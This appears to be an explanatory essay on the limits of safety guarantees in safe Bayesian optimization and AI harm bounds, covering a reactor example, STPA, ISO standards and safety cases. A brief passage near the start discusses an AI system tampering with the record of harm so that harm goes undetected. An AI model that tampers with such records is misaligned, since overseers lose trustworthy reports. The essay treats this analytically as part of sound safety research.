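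Harm can be measured wrongly even when it is defined correctly. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both will probably stay in the credible set until the first recording failure. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, an AI system could avoid the first instance of tampering. After a recording failure, however, the data tend to favour the second theory.

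Each action allowed under the harm bound also carries some risk, and this risk adds up. If each action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over 25 actions is 93%. To keep the total risk over 25 actions below 2% with δ = 0.01, the user would have to reject any action whose bound exceeds 0.04%. In SafeOpt, by contrast, δ covers all the queries in a run.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the method reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. The 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one, and the explosion was the specified harm. The test therefore shows how much reward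 is lost to caution when the theorem's main condition holds, but it provides no evidence about harms that the theories or the definition of harm leave out.

### Can anyone know that the true theory is on the list?

An unsigned forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls the bound a genuine result but objects that there is no guarantee at all if the true theory is not on the list. For a system that acts in the open world, checking that the list includes the true theory would mean checking that the system's whole model of the world is adequate. The note considers the argument circular because this is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

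The note acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly, and their paper contains two partial answers to the objection. They explain that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. This doesn't restore the bound, because a theory can predict every temperature reading correctly and still be wrong about the by-product. They also suggest future work on partial theories, which might remove the need for one theory that describes everything correctly.

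The circularity objection is strongest for a system that could act almost anywhere. For a single reactor, chemists may be able to list the possible side reactions without first knowing which feed rates are safe. Even then, the condition is hard to meet exactly. If a reaction rate can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value usually has a prior probability of zero. The engineer can replace the range with a finite list of values, but the true rate will probably lie between two of them.

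She also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below one in a hundred million. The credible set then drops a theory only once the data have almost completely ruled it out, and a single pessimistic theory in the set is enough to block an action. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one but also makes the method more cautious, much as a larger B does in SafeOpt.

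### Safe exploration and side effects

AI safety researchers have for years treated safe exploration and avoiding side effects as separate problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, describes a small simulated world for testing each one. In the exploration test, an agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and it is given its distance from the nearest water. In the side-effects test, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can never move it again, but the reward depends only on reaching the goal.

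SafeOpt is designed for problems like the island, where a number measures how close the danger is. It does not help with the box unless someone adds a safety function for it. The harm bound could in principle cover both if H includes moving the box somewhere it cannot be recovered from. More recently, Chen and colleagues named five open research problems for self-driving laboratories. These include safe exploration, but not side effects as a separate problem.

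## How should the guarantee be stated, and what must be added to call an experiment safe?

An accurate statement of the guarantee names the quantity the algorithm kept within a limit and lists the theorem's conditions. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions a user can interpret and verify, so the statement should also give the evidence for each condition. Calling the whole experiment safe is a much wider claim, and much of the work needed to support it comes before anyone chooses a safety function.

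### A form of words

For a run on the reactor, the engineer could fill in a form like this one.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | Feed rate, from 21 values between 2 and 4 |
| Chosen by people | Reagents, pressure, cooling flow |
| Measured function and threshold | Average temperature margin, at least 0 |
| Period | 60 batches in June |
| Failure probability | 0.01 for the whole run, over the measurement noise |
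| Safe seed | Feed rate 3; 25 readings taken in May |
| Noise level | R = 0.1; thermometer calibration and repeated readings |
| Lipschitz constant | L = 2; derived from heat capacity and cooling flow |
| Norm bound | B = 2; assumed, no evidence |
| Function stays fixed | New catalyst in May; seed retested every 20 batches |
| Code | Uses the theorem's scaling factor, with a fixed kernel |
| Not covered | By-product, corrosion, single batches hotter than the average |

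The claim then reads: "If the listed assumptions hold, at least 99% of runs like this one keep the reactor's average temperature within its limit at every feed rate tried." The entry for the norm bound shows that the 99% depends on a number nobody has justified. If the code had used a constant scaling factor of 2, the engineer would have to drop the 99% and report only what happened in the 60 batches.

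The period a guarantee covers matters because some theorems limit the failure probability only for each step. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives one such theorem, on "per-iteration safety", for an algorithm modelled on SafeOpt.

The word "average" is also necessary, because Stenger and colleagues define safe optimization as keeping the noisy value from each experiment within a limit. A reader who knows their definition could mistake a claim about average temperatures for one about every batch.

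The form should include any tests used to set up the algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a hard safety constraint rules out a tuning phase, because the scaling factor keeps the search safe. If the engineer found a good value for it by trying several on the reactor, the form should list those trials and any violations in them.

### StageOpt's claim in this form

Sui and colleagues conclude that "the whole sampling process is guaranteed to be safe with high probability." A limited version of that sentence would be:

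Suppose each safety function stays fixed, has a norm of at most B, and has a known Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that every seed point meets all the thresholds, that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known parameter, and that StageOpt uses the theorem's scaling factor with δ/n for each of the n safety functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the run, the noise-free value of every safety function meets its threshold at every setting StageOpt tries. This guarantee does not cover effects that have no safety function or settings that StageOpt does not choose.

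The clinical test needs its own statement, because the paper does not connect it to the theorem:

In 564 trials over 10 weeks with one patient, StageOpt chose the electrode patterns, and the team chose the frequency and amplitude by searching a narrow range. The team recorded no unsafe pattern. The paper does not report what the safety score measured, its threshold, the failure probability or the norm bound, so it gives no basis for applying the theorem to these trials.

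An abstract has no room for this much detail, but it could include the sentence "Given known limits on how the safety scores vary, StageOpt keeps each measured score above its threshold with high probability." This is about as long as the original sentence, and a physician reading it would know to ask what the scores measure.

### What "safe" means in safety standards

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees that write safety standards, defined safety in its 1999 edition as freedom from unacceptable risk. The 2014 edition uses "not tolerable" instead of "unacceptable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes injury and damage to health, property or the environment. The theorem doesn't identify all the harms an experiment could cause or determine which risks people can tolerate, so someone has to do both before calling the experiment safe.

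The guide also advises against using "safe" as a label when it adds no information, because people may take it as a promise that there is no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, the engineer could call her method "temperature-limited optimization".

A narrower name would also have suited the drone experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that their algorithm can tune a real robot "without failures, since no unsafe parameters are evaluated". Their drone crashed when the only constraint was on tracking error, so readers need to know which failures the constraints cover.

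ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera works as designed but misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance through varied tests and monitoring after release. The standard allows for some scenarios staying unknown, but it requires evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

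The standard does not apply to reactors, but its distinction is useful there. The toxic by-product is an unknown hazard until a chemist thinks of it. The engineer can then measure it, limit it or avoid the feed rates that produce it.

### Finding hazards before choosing constraints

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems that people and software control. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). An analysis of the reactor could run as follows.

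1. Define the losses and hazards. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury to workers, illness among customers and damage to the river. It then lists conditions that could lead to them: an overheated reactor, contaminated product leaving the plant, or a reactor wall that has become too thin. The team includes contamination whether or not the plant has a sensor for it.
2. Draw the control structure. The optimizer sends a feed rate to the pump controller, and the thermometer and yield analyser send readings back. An operator can stop the pump. The drawing shows that nobody who chooses or approves a feed rate receives information about the by-product.
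3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks whether it could cause a hazard if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For example, the optimizer may request a feed rate of 3.4 when that rate contaminates the product, or the pump may speed up before the cooling water is flowing.
4. Find out how each unsafe action could come about. The optimizer might request 3.4 because temperature is its only safety reading. The operator might let the batch continue because the screen shows "certified safe".

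The team can then decide how to control each hazard. Temperature may become a safety function, the order of pump and cooling may become a fixed rule in the controller, and contamination may require a laboratory test before the product leaves the plant.

In a common alternative, failure modes and effects analysis, the team goes through the components and considers how each could fail and what would follow. This is good at finding a stuck valve or a faulty thermometer, but it can miss the by-product, which may form while every component works correctly. In STPA, the team looks for hazardous commands even when nothing has failed, but the analysis still depends on what the participants know. If no chemist suspects the side reaction, the team may not list it.

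### The theorem's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For the reactor, the main claim might be that these 60 batches expose nobody to an intolerable risk. It would depend on several narrower claims:

- The team has looked for hazards thoroughly. The evidence could be the STPA records, a review by an outside chemist and reports of accidents at similar plants.
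- The temperature stays within its limit in every batch. The SafeOpt theorem belongs here, together with the evidence for its conditions.
- Contaminated product does not leave the plant. The evidence could be laboratory tests and a rule that holds each batch until its result arrives.
- The wall stays thick enough. At 0.02 mm per batch, 60 batches remove 1.2 mm, which is less than the 2 mm that would make the wall dangerous. This calculation needs a measured starting thickness and evidence that new feed rates don't speed up the corrosion.
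- Someone can notice an unexpected problem and stop the run.

The theorem does not fully support even the claim about temperature, because it covers only averages and the engineer has no evidence for B. She could raise the threshold to allow for variation between batches, and either switch to LoSBO or add an automatic shutdown that does not depend on the optimizer.

Suppose she puts the chance that B is too small at 5%. With δ = 0.01, the probability that the search breaks the temperature limit is at most about 6%. If a shutdown system fails to prevent overheating 1% of the times it has to act, and its failures are independent of the optimizer's, the probability of overheating is at most about 0.06%. But if both systems use the same thermometer and it reads low, they can fail together. The safety case should therefore record what they share.

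### What each addition can catch

| Addition | Hazards it can catch | Hazards it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| More safety functions | Known effects that a sensor can measure and that change smoothly | Sudden or delayed effects, and effects without a sensor |
| Cap on distance from established practice | Unmeasured effects that grow gradually away from familiar settings | Sharp changes nearby, and damage that builds up over time |
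| Independent monitor with a stop rule | Problems that give a measurable warning | Harm that arrives before the shutdown or appears after the run |
| Sampled checks | Effects outside the model that a later test can detect | Rare cases outside the sample, and harm before the result arrives |
| Fallback to standard care | Further exposure to new settings after a warning | Harm before the fallback, harm without a warning, and harms of standard care |

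### The price of more constraints

If the engineer adds nine safety functions to the one for temperature, splitting the failure probability of 0.01 equally among the ten leaves 0.001 for each. This raises the reactor's scaling factor only from 2.46 to 2.51.

The other requirements are much harder to meet. Each function needs a sensor, a noise level, a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant. If the engineer is 95% confident in each norm bound and the possible errors are independent, she can be only about 60% confident that all ten are right. The seed also has to satisfy all ten constraints, and two years of temperature records are evidence for only one of them. A slow measurement of one function can delay the whole search, since the algorithm needs the result before it can update its model of that function.

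More constraints also leave fewer settings to choose from. If each constraint independently rules out 20% of the settings, ten constraints leave about 11%. During the search, the function with the smallest certified radius limits each step. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, warns that an algorithm with a poor seed and cautious exploration settings may never get beyond that seed.

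Two methods reduce part of this burden. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow a kernel that relates different functions, so that temperature readings can improve the estimate of pressure, but the engineer must also justify the assumed relationship. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints, so the engineer doesn't have to divide a failure probability or justify norm bounds. She still needs a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit for each function.

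### Staying close, watching and testing

A cap on the distance from established practice is easy to enforce. The earlier calculation gave a cap of 0.2 from the seed for the by-product.

The cap has to apply to the distance from the established setting rather than from the previous design. Stenger and colleagues describe local Bayesian optimization, in which each new design lies close to the previous one. This can help avoid unstable controllers, but ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction still take the feed rate from 3 to 4. To go beyond the cap, the engineer could test the by-product at 3.2. If the margin there is again 0.3, she can continue to 3.4 by the same calculation.

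Stenger and colleagues mention monitoring during the experiment by operators and automatic safety functions, which abort a trial when they detect dangerous behaviour. The alarm must trigger early enough to allow for the shutdown time. If it triggers 5 degrees below the limit and the shutdown takes one minute, a temperature rising at 2 degrees per minute stays 3 degrees below the limit, but one rising at 10 degrees per minute exceeds it by 5.

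*Safe-SDL* adds checks before a command reaches the equipment. Its protocol records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the predicted result against the laboratory's limits. It then carries out the command under continuous monitoring and confirms the final state. If any stage fails, the protocol aborts the operation, starts a rollback and keeps a log. The idea comes from databases, where software can undo an incomplete transaction. In a laboratory, a rollback can release reserved equipment but can't unmix two chemicals, so the checks before the physical step matter most.

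Sampled checks cover quantities that are too slow or expensive to measure in every experiment. Suppose 5 of 100 batches contain too much by-product. Testing 10 batches at random has a 58% chance of missing all five, and testing 30 has a 16% chance. The engineer can do better by testing the first batch at every new feed rate and holding that batch until the result arrives. A broad chemical analysis may also reveal an unexpected substance that a test for one named substance would miss.

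### Falling back to standard care

SafeOpt-CPC, the method for unobserved quantities that Avery and colleagues published in July 2026, has a fallback built in. Its constraint compares each new treatment with standard care:

q(x) = Y(x) − U + ω.

Y(x) is the patient's outcome under the new treatment, U is an upper limit on the outcome that standard care would have given, and ω is the shortfall that the physician accepts. Suppose the new treatment lowers blood pressure by 12 units and U is 14. The treatment passes if ω is 3, which makes q equal to 1, but fails if ω is 1, which makes q equal to −1. Whenever the algorithm falls back on standard care, the method sets q to ω, so standard care always passes.

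Avery and colleagues tested the method with an allowed violation rate of 10% and ten repetitions per experiment. In the reaction simulator, "standard care" meant randomly choosing a temperature between 100 and 120 and a pH between 0.7 and 0.9. Ordinary Bayesian optimization violated the constraint far more often than allowed, while SafeOpt-CPC stayed below the limit. Most of the violations SafeOpt-CPC registered were not real, because U is usually higher than what standard care would have achieved.

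With a small ω, noisy data or a poor prediction of standard care, the algorithm falls back on standard care more often and learns less about new treatments. If the patient population changes over time, a variant uses standard care at every other step to keep its comparison data current, which leaves only half of the steps for the search. In the tests, none of which involved patients, the upper limit U became unreliable when the method gave the earlier data the wrong weights.

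The method also needs enough steps. It sets its internal target for the violation rate below the allowed rate, to leave room for early mistakes. With the paper's settings and an adjustment that starts at zero, this target is about 3% in a run of 100 steps but negative in a run of 50. A short trial would therefore need a more cautious start or faster adjustment.

Avery and colleagues state their theorem as a probability for each step, but the online method behind it limits the share of steps with violations over the whole run. A 10% limit over 100 steps allows ten violations, which could all occur in a row. A hospital would need to know which guarantee it can rely on.

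While a patient receives standard care, physicians know from long experience what its unmeasured effects are likely to be. A temperature or comfort constraint gives no such assurance. But the algorithm returns to standard care only in response to the outcome it measures. If a new drug controls blood pressure well but slowly damages the kidneys, blood pressure readings will not trigger that return. A separate kidney test could detect the damage, and a physician with authority to stop the drug could then do so.

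### Questions for a reviewer

1. What does each safety function measure, who set its threshold, and why there?
2. Does the limit apply to an average or to every single trial?
3. Does the stated probability cover one step, one run or a share of all steps?
4. Which settings did the algorithm choose, and who chose the others?
5. What evidence supports the seed, the noise level, the Lipschitz constant and the norm bound?
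6. Does the code use the theorem's scaling factor? If the authors tuned a constant instead, what happened in the tuning trials?
7. Did the software refit the kernel during the run? Stenger and colleagues cite a racing-car study that reported violations because of badly chosen model parameters.
8. How many independent runs were there, and what failure rate can they rule out?
9. Who looked for hazards before the authors chose the constraints, and which hazards did they leave without a constraint?
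10. What did the authors measure that the algorithm did not see, and for how long after the last experiment?
11. Who could stop a trial, on what sign, and do the results include the trials they stopped?
12. Is the abstract still accurate if "safe" gives way to the name of the measured quantity?
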